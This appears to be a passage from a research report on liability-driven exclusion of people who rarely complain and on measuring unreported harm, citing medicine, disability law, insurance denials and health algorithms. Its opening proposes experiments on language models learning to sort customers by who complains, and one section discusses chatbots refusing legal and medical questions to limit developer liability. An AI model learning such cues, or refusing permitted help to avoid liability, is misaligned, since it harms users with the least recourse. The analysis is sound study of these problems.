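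An experiment by Williams and colleagues gives reason to expect that the model would learn to sort customers. Their model found a cue for telling users apart when only 2% of them rewarded harmful advice. A newer model might resist, since GPT-6.1-sol almost never followed a secret sales goal, but an instruction is easier to ignore than repeated training.

The result could also depend on how the developer treats customers who stay silent. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) warns that users who give no positive feedback aren't necessarily dissatisfied. Complaint data carries the opposite risk, that the developer mistakes silence for satisfaction. If the developer counts every silent customer as a success, 98% of wrong refusals in group B look like good decisions, as they did in the appeal records of the company with 40 reviewers. If the developer instead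 leaves out refused customers who stayed silent, the only wrong refusals left in either group are those that drew complaints. The model would see fewer examples from group B, but none of them would teach it that wrong refusals there are safe.

In a second round, the researchers could submit pairs of requests that differ only in one more realistic cue, such as awkward English, a passive manner or a note that the customer has never complained. It would be especially worrying if a model trained only on account numbers also began refusing people who wrote poorly, because that would mean it was using what it had already learned about who complains.

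Existing tests include some of what an experiment on this question would need. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) compares a neutral instruction with a private one that tells a customer service agent to avoid cash refunds but doesn't tell it to deceive anyone. Ng and colleagues built a simulation with 2,500 complaint scenarios that records how much discretionary compensation the model offers. After they trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to handle complaints better, its average offer fell by nearly half while its ratings for fair treatment improved.

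In the same results, a related model, Qwen3-32B, first offered compensation in its opening reply 92% of the time, when customers had revealed less than a fifth of the relevant information. A model that offers compensation so early has little opportunity to work out who would complain, which suggests that the experiment would have to give it enough information about the customer before it decides.

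## When does fear of liability exclude people instead of harming them?

If an operator pays too little for injuries to one group, stronger legal rights for that group can make those injuries more expensive. They can also reduce the group's access to the service, because the operator may exclude people in the group instead of protecting them. A surgeon can avoid liability for a death in surgery by refusing to operate, and a company can avoid a wrongful dismissal suit by not hiring the person who might bring it.

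### An AI tool for two groups of patients

*AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) shows how this could happen in medicine. The paper starts from a 2024 federal rule that bars health care providers who receive federal money from discriminating through their use of clinical algorithms. The rule was still in force in October 2026, although agencies are under an executive order to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority.

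In the model, an AI tool recommends one of two treatments, only one of which is right for the patient. The firm that makes the tool chooses how accurate it will be for each of two groups. Accuracy costs more for the disadvantaged group, for instance because the firm has less data about its members. A physician then decides for each patient whether to consult the tool, and the firm earns a fee for each consultation.

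The physician begins with an opinion about the right treatment, held with a confidence anywhere from 50% to 100%. Consulting the tool costs the patient something, such as a fee or unease about AI, and brings the physician a reward, such as reimbursement. If the tool is less accurate for the disadvantaged group and the physician follows a wrong recommendation for one of its members, the physician faces liability. The physician consults the tool when

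(ρ − u) × b > c − θr + (1 − ρ) × θℓ

Here ρ is the tool's accuracy, u is the physician's own confidence, b is the benefit of the right treatment, c is the patient's cost, r is the physician's reward, and ℓ is the expected liability for an error. θ is the weight the physician gives to money and legal risk compared with the patient's health. The last term applies only to the disadvantaged group.

For example, suppose b is 100, c is 25, r is 20, θ is 1, and the tool is 70% accurate for disadvantaged patients. Without liability, the physician consults it whenever their own confidence is below 65%, which is 30% of cases. With a liability of 30 per error, the physician consults it in 12% of cases, and with a liability of 50, in none. Although the tool is just as accurate as before, the liability rule meant to protect these patients leads the physician to stop using it for them.

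### Why use falls and then rises

The firm loses fees when the physician stops consulting the tool, so it has a reason to improve accuracy for the disadvantaged group. As liability rises, each error costs the physician more, but the tool makes fewer errors. Under the model's cost assumptions, use of the tool falls while its accuracy for the group is below 75% and rises once accuracy is above 75%.

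The firm can also make the tool equally accurate for both groups, which in this model removes the liability. The table continues the example with groups of equal size. Accuracy costs twice as much for the disadvantaged group, and the firm's fee is set so that without liability it would choose 90% accuracy for the advantaged group and 70% for the disadvantaged group.

| Liability per error | Accuracy, advantaged / disadvantaged | Advantaged cases in which the physician uses AI | Disadvantaged cases in which the physician uses AI |
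|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% / 70% | 70% | 30% |
| 11.5 | 90% / 72% | 70% | 28% |
| 11.6 or more | 77% / 77% | 43% | 43% |

Here the firm switches to equal accuracy before the tool reaches 75% for the disadvantaged group, so use recovers in a single jump. If the firm earned a somewhat higher fee, use could begin to recover before the switch. The model's formulas imply that the earlier fall in those cases is at most about 4 percentage points. The larger danger is an existing tool that nobody improves, as in the first example. The firm may also give up on the disadvantaged group if the fee is too low.

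### When equal accuracy hurts both groups

If a regulator requires equal accuracy but there is no liability, the firm again chooses 77% for everyone. Advantaged patients lose 13 points of accuracy and disadvantaged patients gain 7, because making the tool worse for one group is cheaper for the firm than making it much better for the other.

Disadvantaged patients would also be worse off with a better tool, though the reason is less obvious. The physician now uses it in 43% of their cases instead of 30%, and each use subtracts 25 from the patient's benefit. Their average net benefit falls from 71.3 to 71.0, while the advantaged group's falls from 73.3 to 71.0. If the physician had never used AI, both groups would have averaged 75.

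So the harm depends on the physician's reward for using a tool that isn't worth its cost to many patients. When liability is close to zero, the model's formulas imply that the mandate can hurt the disadvantaged group only if a physician who cared solely about patients would never have used the original tool on them. Luan and colleagues note that if using AI hurt the physician's reputation enough to outweigh the payment, the mandate would leave disadvantaged patients better off. The result is at least as much a case against paying physicians for each use as it is a case against requiring equal accuracy.

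The avoidance result also depends on strong assumptions. The model leaves out malpractice, so the physician faces no liability for failing to consult the tool. The physician bears all the liability and the firm bears none. Equal accuracy removes that liability completely, which the actual rule does not promise. The model also assumes that the physician knows the tool's accuracy for each group. Luan and colleagues have no data on whether physicians behave this way. They point out that openly using AI less for one race would itself be illegal, so any avoidance would probably be hidden in judgments that are hard to audit, such as how uncertain a diagnosis must be before a doctor consults the tool.

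### Surgeons with published death rates

Heart surgery provides field evidence of avoidance, although the threat was a bad score rather than a lawsuit. In December 1991, New York began publishing death rates for coronary bypass surgeons' patients, adjusted for how sick those patients were. If the adjustment misses some of a patient's risk, a surgeon can protect their score by turning that patient down.

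Werner, Asch and Polsky (2005), in *Racial Profiling*, examined whether this would hurt minority patients, whom physicians might assume to be at higher risk. Among patients hospitalized for heart attacks, they compared the treatment of white patients with that of Black and Hispanic patients before and after New York published its first bypass report. The racial gap in bypass surgery widened significantly in New York but did not change significantly in comparison states. Gaps in two other heart procedures, which the report did not score, changed no more in New York than elsewhere, so a general worsening of care for minorities is a less likely explanation.

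The gap later shrank to about its earlier size. A study by Dana Mukamel and colleagues, supported by the Commonwealth Fund, found that the reports could also improve minority patients' access to the best surgeons. Both findings can be true because Werner and colleagues studied who got an operation, while Mukamel's team studied who performed it. Dranove and colleagues (2003) concluded that report cards worsened health outcomes, particularly for sicker patients, at least in the short run.

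The evidence is stronger for angioplasty, in which a doctor opens a blocked artery with a balloon or stent. New York and Massachusetts publish results for this procedure too. Heart attack patients who were in shock or had suffered cardiac arrest had 42% lower odds of getting an angioplasty in those two states than in other states, according to Penn LDI, a health policy institute. BIDMC's *How do public 'report cards' affect physicians' treatment decisions?* (2018) describes a survey sent to 456 cardiologists in the two states. Of those who replied, 65% had avoided a medically indicated angioplasty, though doctors who resented the scores may have been more likely to reply.

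In 2006 New York stopped counting patients in shock in its angioplasty reports. Doctors there became 28% more likely to perform high-risk procedures, compared with a 9% increase in other states, according to Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology (2016). Hospital deaths among heart attack patients in shock fell by 24%, compared with 9% elsewhere. This is the best sign that the reports had led to deaths by discouraging doctors from treating these patients.

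### Disabled workers after 1992

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) created a more direct legal threat. From July 1992 it banned discrimination against disabled people in hiring, pay and firing, and required employers to make reasonable accommodations, such as special equipment or part-time schedules. It first covered employers with at least 25 workers, and later those with at least 15.

Acemoglu and Angrist (2001), in *Consequences of Employment Protection?*, used census survey data to compare disabled and nondisabled people before and after the ADA. Disabled men aged 21 to 39 had been working about 20 weeks a year. Compared with 1987, and relative to nondisabled men, they worked 1.4 fewer weeks in 1993 and 2.9 fewer in 1995. For disabled women of the same age, the relative drop had reached 5 weeks by 1994. Acemoglu and Angrist found no clear effect on disabled women over 40. Employment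 fell more in states where workers filed more ADA complaints, although for young men that pattern disappeared later in the period.

A law against discrimination could discourage hiring because employers seem to face less legal risk when they turn down a disabled applicant than when they hire one and later dismiss them. Of the ADA charges that workers filed directly with the federal employment commission through September 1997, 63% concerned dismissals and similar decisions, and only 9% concerned hiring. Hiring of younger disabled workers did fall, while dismissals and departures did not clearly change.

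But the cost of accommodating disabled employees probably deterred employers more than the risk of lawsuits did. Acemoglu and Angrist roughly estimated that lawsuits cost an employer $1.50 to $12 a week for each disabled employee, and accommodation $23. In *Disaggregating Employment Protection*, Jolls and Prescott (2004) used differences between earlier state laws to separate the two effects. They attributed the immediate drop in employment to the accommodation requirement, and later declines to something other than the ADA.

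Later work also disputes whether the law reduced disabled people's employment in general. Acemoglu and Angrist counted people as disabled if a health problem limited their work, but the ADA also protects people whose disabilities don't. Lise, Pastorino and Pistaferri separated the two groups in *Revisiting the Employment Effects of the Americans with Disabilities Act* (2023). Using data up to 2010, they estimated that employment fell by 12.9 percentage points among people with work limitations but rose by about 12 points among people with other disabilities. The gain is less certain, because their survey added questions about disability in 1990 and the earlier trend for this group is hard to interpret. The National Academies' *Workforce and Workplace Trends in Disability and Disability Policy* (2025) reports that employment fell by 6.9 points for both groups combined.

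Their cost figures help explain the difference. Accommodating a worker with a work limitation cost about $1,700 on average, roughly twice as much as for a worker with another disability. When a worker with a work limitation left, the expected legal cost was roughly $325, before the employer's own legal fees. About 8.2% of departures led to a complaint, 19.8% of complaints succeeded, and the average award was about $20,000.

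Two other studies weaken the case that legal protection discourages employers from hiring disabled people. Armour, Button and Hollands (2023) found that most expansions of federal and state disability law were associated with more hiring. Ameri, Schur and colleagues (2018), in *The Disability Employment Puzzle*, sent fictional applications for 6,016 accounting jobs. Applicants who disclosed a disability received 26% fewer expressions of interest. The gap was concentrated among experienced applicants and at small private companies that the ADA doesn't cover. If fear of the ADA were the main reason employers avoided disabled applicants, the gap should have been larger at companies the law covers.

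### Why a refusal rarely leads to a claim

American law generally treats causing harm more severely than failing to prevent it. In most states, a passerby has no duty to rescue a stranger, but someone who starts a rescue and botches it can be liable. A doctor can usually decline a new patient but owes careful treatment to one they accept.

A person refused a service also has trouble with nearly every step of seeking recourse. Even if they know that someone considered their case, they have to show that the operator owed them the service and that getting it would have changed the outcome. A patient whom no surgeon would accept has to prove what an operation would have achieved, whereas a patient with a surgical instrument left inside them has an X-ray as evidence. A group can therefore have strong recourse when a service injures it but very weak recourse when it never gets the service.

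Some refusals do create liability. Hospitals that take Medicare and have emergency departments must screen anyone who arrives and stabilize those with an emergency. An insurer that wrongly refuses to pay can be in breach of contract, and the ADA lets rejected applicants sue for disability discrimination. In Acemoglu and Angrist's model, if rejected applicants sued often enough, the threat of lawsuits would act like a subsidy for hiring disabled people.

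### Chatbots that decline to answer

A chatbot's developer faces a similar imbalance with medical and legal questions. If the chatbot gives a tenant the wrong deadline for answering an eviction notice, the tenant has a written record of the mistake. But a tenant who misses the deadline after the chatbot only said to consult a lawyer is unlikely to bring a claim against the developer.

Suppose 100 tenants without lawyers ask a chatbot for the deadline. If it answers and is right 95% of the time, it misleads five of them. If it refuses and half of them guess wrong, 50 miss the deadline, but the developer has no wrong answers to defend. Tenants who can call a lawyer lose only a few minutes. Refusing therefore does far more harm to people who have nowhere else to ask, and legal-aid organizations already turn away about half of eligible applicants.

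The evidence on whom chatbots refuse is weak. In the 2024 biography tests, one model refused less educated foreign users unusually often, but those users were fictional, so the tests could not show whether anyone found help elsewhere. A useful study would give current models the same medical and legal questions from users with and without a doctor or lawyer, then follow real users after a refusal. It would also need to separate out justified refusals. For example, a model that is usually wrong about drug doses should not recommend one, and a model should tell a user with chest pain to call an ambulance instead of answering at length.

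Developers also have a reason to let their chatbots answer, because users who get too many refusals can switch to another chatbot in seconds, unlike a patient in shock whom a cardiologist turns away.

### Predicting harm or exclusion

An operator that cares only about money has three options for each person, and each costs it something:

careful service = k

careless service = h × p

refusal = m + R

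Taking care costs the operator k. Careless service costs it hp on average, where h is the chance of injuring the person and p is the operator's average cost per injury. Refusing costs it m + R, where m is the profit it would have made and R is any expected penalty for the refusal. The operator chooses the option with the lowest cost. In this example, the profit is $50, care costs $80 and prevents every injury, and careless service injures 2% of people.

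| Cost of an injury to the operator | Penalty for refusing | Careful service | Careless service | Refusal | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $0 | $80 | $20 | $50 | Careless service |
| $5,000 | $0 | $80 | $100 | $50 | Refusal |
| $5,000 | $40 | $80 | $100 | $90 | Careful service |

Raising the cost of an injury from $1,000 to $5,000 ends the careless service but leaves the people it injured with no service. Either a $40 penalty for refusing them or a cost of care below $50 would get them careful service.

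The comparison fits most of the cases above. Disabled workers who were expensive to accommodate lost jobs, while those who were cheaper to accommodate seem to have gained them. A surgeon can't remove all the risk from a very sick patient, so k is high, and can give the slot to someone healthier, so m is low. For a chatbot, m may be less than a cent, so even a tiny legal risk can make refusal the cheapest option. People who rarely claim have a low p, so they are more likely to get careless service than to be excluded.

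An investigator could estimate these costs before a system launches, but the prediction also depends on whether the operator can tell in advance which people will be expensive. If it can't, it has to improve the service for everyone, raise its prices or withdraw. The comparison also doesn't measure how much a refusal hurts people. Soldiers who couldn't sue got fewer tests without measurable harm, but a heart attack patient in shock may die without the procedure.

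## How can harm be measured when the people harmed do not complain?

Operators and regulators usually look for harm by counting complaints, appeals and lawsuits. In those records, someone who got careless service and said nothing looks the same as someone who got good service. Investigators can find out what happened to people who stay silent in other ways, but most of these methods require data that only the operator or a government agency holds.

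### Why appeals can't reveal the error rate

In 2024, patients and doctors won 80.7% of their Medicare Advantage appeals but appealed only 11.5% of denials. If they had appealed every denial, the share overturned would have been:

share overturned = (0.115 × 0.807) + (0.885 × u)

Nobody knows what share of the unappealed denials would have been overturned on appeal. If every denial had been appealed, the share overturned could have been anywhere from 9.3%, if none of those extra appeals succeeded, to 97.8%, if all of them did. Statisticians call this a selection problem. The uncertainty comes from who appeals, so more years of appeal records wouldn't narrow the range.

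The width of the range is the share of denials that nobody appealed. Suppose appeals succeed 80% of the time in two groups, but one group appeals 20% of its denials and the other only 2%. If every denial were appealed, between 16% and 96% would be overturned in the first group and between 1.6% and 99.6% in the second. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the overturn rate about the group that rarely appeals.

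Assuming that doctors appeal their strongest cases narrows the range, because neither u nor the total can then be higher than 80.7%. The assumption is plausible, but some patients with strong cases have nobody to file an appeal for them.

Overturn rates for one kind of care also don't apply to another. In the American Medical Association article *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*, Henry infers that many patients who didn't appeal denials of long-term or rehabilitation hospital care would probably have received it if they had. Some surely would have, but most appeals over this kind of care fail, so if the unappealed cases were similar, most of those patients would have lost too.

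### Random audits

The most direct solution is to audit a random sample of cases, whether or not anyone complained. Experts independently decide whether the operator got each case right. They shouldn't know who appealed, since that could influence them.

The US Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General provides a good model in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). The office drew a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed every file, and physicians read the medical records in some of them. The reviewers concluded that 13% of the denied requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. Some insurers had applied stricter criteria, such as requiring an x-ray before a more advanced scan. Others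 had asked for more documents when the file already contained enough.

That 13% is near the bottom of the 9.3% to 97.8% range, but the figures come from different years, and a successful appeal doesn't always mean the denial was wrong.

The audit also suggests that successful appeals undercount improper denials. In 2018, insurers reversed 86,193 of about 1.5 million prior authorization denials on appeal, or just under 6%. If 13% of that year's denials involved requests that met Medicare's rules, as in the audit, appeals left at least half of those denials in place.

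Comparing groups takes many more files. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs roughly this many cases in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' error rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. The auditor needs about 1,055 cases per group to tell an error rate of 5% from one of 8%, but only about 140 to tell 5% from 15%. If the inspector general's 250 denials had come equally from two groups with error rates of 5% and 8%, the audit would have had about a one-in-six chance of detecting the difference.

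The auditor also has to measure wrong denials as a share of all requests, rather than as a share of denials. Suppose 10% of denials are wrong in both groups, but the insurer denies 12% of one group's requests and 24% of the other's. Wrong denials then affect 1.2% of requests in the first group and 2.4% in the second. Neither measure counts people who gave up before making a request.

Random audits are most likely to fail because of incomplete files. Experts can read only what the operator kept, and patients without an advocate may have less complete files. If the experts treat unclear denials as correct, they will miss more of the errors against these patients. An auditor can ask a smaller sample of patients and doctors for the missing records, but this is slow and some won't reply.

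### Estimating what goes unreported

Investigators who can't run an audit may be able to estimate the number of victims from the number of complaints. To do this they need the claim rate, the share of victims who complain, which is hard to find out. If one victim in ten complains, 20 complaints would mean about 200 victims.

In *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (2018), Raval, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), used company records from nine consumer protection cases to compare the zip codes of victims with those of people who had complained about the same companies. Complaints per victim were 61% lower in an entirely Black zip code than in one with no Black residents, after adjustment for characteristics such as income and education. The difference was 43% for an entirely Hispanic zip code.

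Raw complaint counts don't show the full extent of harm in Black communities. Raval, in *Which Communities Complain to Policymakers?*, found that more heavily Black communities file more complaints per resident. The victim lists suggest that this is because their residents are victimized more often, rather than because they complain more readily. When Raval gave extra weight to complaints from areas where victims rarely complain, the estimated victimization rate in heavily Black areas was more than three times the rate in areas with few Black residents.

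The complaint rate also depended heavily on the size of the loss. One company drew 0.35 complaints per 1,000 victims, who had lost roughly $40 to $90 each. A fake business opportunity that cost people about $2,800 each drew 144 per 1,000. The racial gap appeared in frauds with both small and large losses. Raval took this as evidence against the idea that victims in minority areas just didn't know they had been cheated or where to complain, since people who lose thousands of dollars have good reason to find out.

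This method works for private harms, so it is especially relevant to insurance and lending. But it requires a list of victims, and an estimate from one kind of fraud may not apply to another. Raval also used only cases with at least 150 complaints, which leaves out companies whose victims rarely complained.

Duplicate reports offer a way to estimate reporting without a list of victims. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, studied reports to city governments about problems such as damaged street trees. A neighborhood with few reports may have healthy trees or quiet residents. But once one person has reported a fallen branch, the city knows that it exists, and the speed at which other people report the same branch shows how readily residents speak up:

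reporting rate = duplicate reports / total time between the first report and the end of observation

Suppose two neighborhoods each report 50 fallen branches, and the city inspects each branch four days after the first report. That gives 200 days of observation in each neighborhood. If residents of the first neighborhood file 40 duplicate reports in that time, the reporting rate is 0.2 a day for each branch, and a new branch takes five days on average to be reported. If residents of the second file 10, the average is 20 days. Among branches that would lie there for 10 days, about 14% would go unreported in the first neighborhood and 61% in the second.

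The calculation assumes that people report independently and at a steady rate. Liu and colleagues applied a more detailed version to more than 200,000 requests about New York's street trees, adjusting for the type of problem and the condition of the tree. They estimated that a hazardous tree in poor condition goes unreported for 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 in Queens. Reporting was faster in neighborhoods with higher incomes and more college graduates.

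The method doesn't easily handle private problems, such as bedbugs in an apartment, because passersby can't report them. It would struggle with a wrongly denied operation for the same reason. It could work for a software fault that affects many users, and Liu and colleagues suggest applying it to bug reports.

Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing*, used location instead of duplicates. Floods tend to affect adjoining areas, so if a neighborhood reports nothing while those around it are under water, it has probably flooded too. Their model estimates the chance of a flood from nearby areas and the chance that residents would report one from features such as income and race. After no report arrives, the chance of a flood is:

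f(1 − r) / [f(1 − r) + (1 − f)]

Here f is the chance of a flood suggested by the neighbors, and r is the chance that residents would report one. If f is 60% and r is 90%, silence lowers the chance of a flood to 13%. If r is only 10%, the chance is still 57%.

Agostini and colleagues tested the model on flood reports from Hurricane Ida, which hit New York in 2021. They fitted it to reports from roughly the first four hours and checked it against later ones. Given one area that later reported a flood and one that didn't, the model ranked the reporting area higher 68% of the time, compared with 63% to 65% for simpler methods. The improvement is modest, and the later reports used for the test also miss floods in neighborhoods where people seldom report them. The model also assumes that nobody reports a flood that didn't happen. To adapt it to insurance, researchers would need to know which denials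 are related, as neighboring areas are in a flood, for instance because the same faulty rule produced them.

### Changing only the signs of recourse

An investigator with access to a system can test whether it treats people differently when they appear able to challenge its decisions. The investigator starts with real files for which experts have determined the right answer, then makes two copies of each with the same medical or financial facts. One copy also includes a letter stating that a lawyer represents the patient. If the system wrongly refuses more of the copies without the letter, patients who appear to have a lawyer are better protected from its errors. A patient advocate's name or a note about an earlier complaint could replace the letter.

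A lawyer's letter also makes a file longer and more formal, so a third copy should contain a similar letter from someone with no legal training. The investigator should resubmit some files unchanged to see how often the answer varies by chance, and change an important fact in others to check that the system responds to facts. Priest used controls like these in the study of bank complaints.

Paired tests need fewer files because they compare two versions of the same file. Suppose the letter prevents a wrong refusal in 5% of files and causes one in 2%. Detecting that net difference of 3 percentage points takes about 600 files, each tested in both versions. Comparing separate groups with error rates of 5% and 8% takes about 2,110 files in total.

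A test that compares two copies of a claim, one with a lawyer's letter, should cover the whole process, because the software might recommend the same answer for both but send the one with the letter to a more experienced reviewer. Outsiders can rarely run such a test on an insurer, because submitting invented claims could be fraud, so the insurer or a regulator has to provide a test version of the system. The results also don't show how many people the system has harmed, since few real patients send a lawyer's letter.

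### When appeal rights change

Changes in the law can show how real decisions respond to recourse. Suppose a state introduces automatic outside review when an insurer upholds a Medicaid denial, but changes nothing for people with marketplace plans. Researchers would compare the two groups before and after:

effect = (change in harm among Medicaid patients) − (change in harm among marketplace patients)

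If wrong denials fell from 30 to 22 per 1,000 requests in Medicaid and from 20 to 18 in the marketplace, the estimated effect would be 6 fewer wrong denials per 1,000 requests. Researchers would have to measure wrong denials with the same random audit in both periods. If they counted appeals instead, the new right could make Medicaid look worse by prompting more appeals, even as it began to reduce wrong denials.

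This comparison works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. A law may also change more than recourse, as Secure Communities did when it made immigrant workers afraid of deportation. An insurer may respond before the law takes effect, which would make the "before" figures too low.

Displacement can mislead researchers too. Suppose the groups are the same size, and the insurer responds to the new law by moving reviewers from marketplace files to Medicaid files. Wrong denials might fall by 6 per 1,000 in Medicaid and rise by 6 in the marketplace. The formula would give an improvement of 12, although the total number of wrong denials hadn't changed. Researchers should therefore publish the change in each group as well as the difference.

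### Pooling individual reports

A patient with a denial letter can't tell from that letter alone whether the denial was an isolated mistake or part of a pattern. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that reports have to be combined before they can reveal harm to a group. It notes that many reporting systems don't deliberately combine them and seem to have had little impact beyond the individual reports.

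*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for identifying overrepresented groups as reports arrive. The method compares each group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who uses the system. If a group makes up 10% of loan applicants but files 20% of the reports, it is overrepresented by a factor of 2. After every report, the method updates a score for each group and flags any group whose score passes a threshold. The threshold is high enough to limit false alarms even with repeated checks of many groups.

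Overrepresentation may mean only that a group reports more readily. Dai and colleagues deal with this by assuming a limit on the difference. If a group is overrepresented by at least a factor β, and its ratio of reports to harms is at most b times the average, then

relative harm ≥ β / b

where relative harm is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. With β at 1.75 and b at 1.25, the group suffers harm at least 1.4 times as often as average.

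They tested the method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. One version would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 in March 2021, after 61 reports. They also simulated reports from mortgage applicants whom three large lenders had refused. When every refused applicant filed a report, the same version flagged its first group after an average of 519 reports. Financially healthy applicants in the flagged groups were refused mortgages about 1.65 times as often as average.

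The limit b protects against false alarms from groups that report a lot, but it doesn't help the method find groups that report very little. Overrepresentation equals relative harm multiplied by relative reporting. A group that suffers twice the average harm but reports it at a fifth of the average rate will file only 40% of the reports its size would suggest, so the method won't flag it. The method would also miss the drift at the company with 40 reviewers if the groups are equally large, because the company expects the same number of claims from each group and neither would be overrepresented.

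The vaccine test avoided some of this problem because manufacturers and health professionals had to report certain cases. Where reporting is voluntary, investigators could estimate the harm to each group by dividing its number of reports by its claim rate, but they would first need an audit or a list of victims to estimate that rate.

### Telling drift from ordinary bias

Even an accurate measurement of unequal harm doesn't prove that liability minimization caused it. If liability minimization is the cause, then among groups with the same needs and risks, those that file fewer claims should suffer more harm, and the gap should widen as the operator tries harder to reduce claims.

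The company with 40 reviewers shows why it helps to vary how hard the operator optimizes. In the first row below, both groups have a claim rate of 20%, but the software makes more mistakes about group B. In the second, the software makes equal mistakes about both groups, but group B's claim rate is only 2%.

| Source of the difference | Injuries with reviewers split equally (A / B) | Injuries with claims minimized (A / B) |
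|---|---|---|
| Mistakes before review: 100 in A, 150 in B | 13.5 / 20.3 | 16.6 / 16.6 |
| Claim rates: 20% in A, 2% in B | 13.5 / 13.5 | 4.3 / 42.8 |

Minimizing claims closes the gap in mistakes between two groups when both claim at the same rate, because it sends more reviewers to the group with more mistakes, but it opens a gap when one group rarely claims. A regulator could look for this pattern by having the operator train several copies of its software with different weights on the cost of complaints and run them on the same audited files. The groups should have equal weight in the training data, because software trained to reduce total complaints may favor a larger group just because it files more of them.

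Accounting for differences in need is harder. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, from June 2026, found that insurers denied 40% of requests for skilled nursing stays from people who already lived in nursing homes, and 11% of requests from everyone else. Many residents presumably have trouble filing an appeal, so the gap could reflect harm shifting onto people less able to contest it. But some insurers said that residents could get therapy in their own nursing home or were too impaired to take part in daily sessions, according to LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*. LeadingAge, which represents care providers, suspects that the insurers wanted to save money.

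Investigators would need to compare residents with other patients who had similar diagnoses and were equally able to take part in therapy, then check whether any remaining gap was larger among people who rarely appeal. The inspector general plans to review in depth a sample of case files on care after a hospital stay, which could provide some of this information.

Investigators can also adjust for too much. If they measure need by the care an insurer approved in earlier years, people it wrongly refused will seem healthier than they are, and the adjustment will hide part of the harm.

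Using the same audit to estimate both harm and the claim rate can also create a false appearance of drift. The claim rate is a group's successful appeals divided by its estimated number of wrong denials. If the audit happens to overestimate wrong denials in one group, that group will appear to suffer more harm and to claim less often, just as it would under drift. Investigators can avoid this by using half of the audited files to estimate harm and the other half to estimate the claim rate.

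### Missing data, closed records and small groups

Many records don't say which group a person belongs to. Dai and colleagues couldn't look for racial differences in the vaccine reports because the reports didn't include race. Researchers can estimate race from names and addresses, as Elzayn and colleagues did for tax audits, but this introduces errors. A test for drift can partly avoid the problem because it needs groups with different claim rates, which don't have to be racial groups. For example, an insurer already knows who has appealed before and who asked for a form in another language.

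Access to data is a bigger obstacle. Raval could use the company records as an FTC employee, and New York's parks department gave Liu and colleagues confidential data that let them remove repeat reports by the same person. The inspector general urged CMS to collect data on individual Medicare Advantage requests, including the type of service and the contractor that handled the request. CMS did not explicitly agree or disagree with the recommendations in the report on nursing stays.

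Small groups are hard to study even with full access. When two groups are equally overrepresented in the reports, Dai and colleagues' method takes longer to flag the smaller one, and in the mortgage test they dropped groups that made up less than 0.1% of applicants. Similarly, an auditor with only 300 denials in each of two groups could reliably tell an error rate of 5% from one of about 11%, but not from 8%. The auditor could combine several years of denials, but the insurer may replace its software before there are enough.

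## Can the system's objective be changed so that unclaimed harm counts?

Once an operator has measured unreported harm, the most direct way to make its system respond to that harm is to train or manage the system on measured harm instead of claims. The best evidence that this can work comes from a health algorithm whose original target was cost rather than liability.

### From cost to illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied commercial software that a large academic hospital used to choose patients for a program offering extra nursing and appointments. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrollment if their risk scores were in the top 3%. The software didn't use race as an input, but its developers had trained it to predict each patient's medical spending as a stand-in for medical need. At that cutoff, Black patients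 had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, and white patients had 3.8.

The software predicted spending about equally well for Black and white patients. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because Black patients had worse access to it. A cost target leaves out illness that goes untreated, just as a count of claims leaves out harm that patients never complain about.

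Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models in the same way, changing only what each one predicted.

| What the model predicts | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs in top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

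Predicting illness nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. The group chosen this way accounted for less of the hospital's total spending, but almost as much of its spending on emergencies and hospital stays (18.2%, compared with 18.7%), which is the kind of spending such programs are meant to prevent.

The software's manufacturer confirmed the bias using its own data on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. These results came from existing records, not from using the new target in patient care.

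Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, repeated the comparison on artificial records that imitate the originals. Switching the prediction target from cost to illness narrowed the racial gap in prediction errors by 0.47 conditions per patient, to about 0.13. They warn that an audit can't detect bias in the outcome it treats as the truth. That could matter here because a count of illnesses includes only diagnosed ones. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that barriers to care leave illnesses undiagnosed in vulnerable groups, so the illness count may have a weaker form of the flaw that cost had.

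In *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026) followed 9,266 high-risk Medicaid patients in a working program in Washington State. Some clinics switched from ranking patients by their risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay to ranking them by how much outreach would reduce that risk. Each month, these clinics' patients had 92 fewer visits and stays per 1,000 patients than the roughly 188 the researchers would have expected under the old ranking. The researchers found no clear difference in the effect by race.

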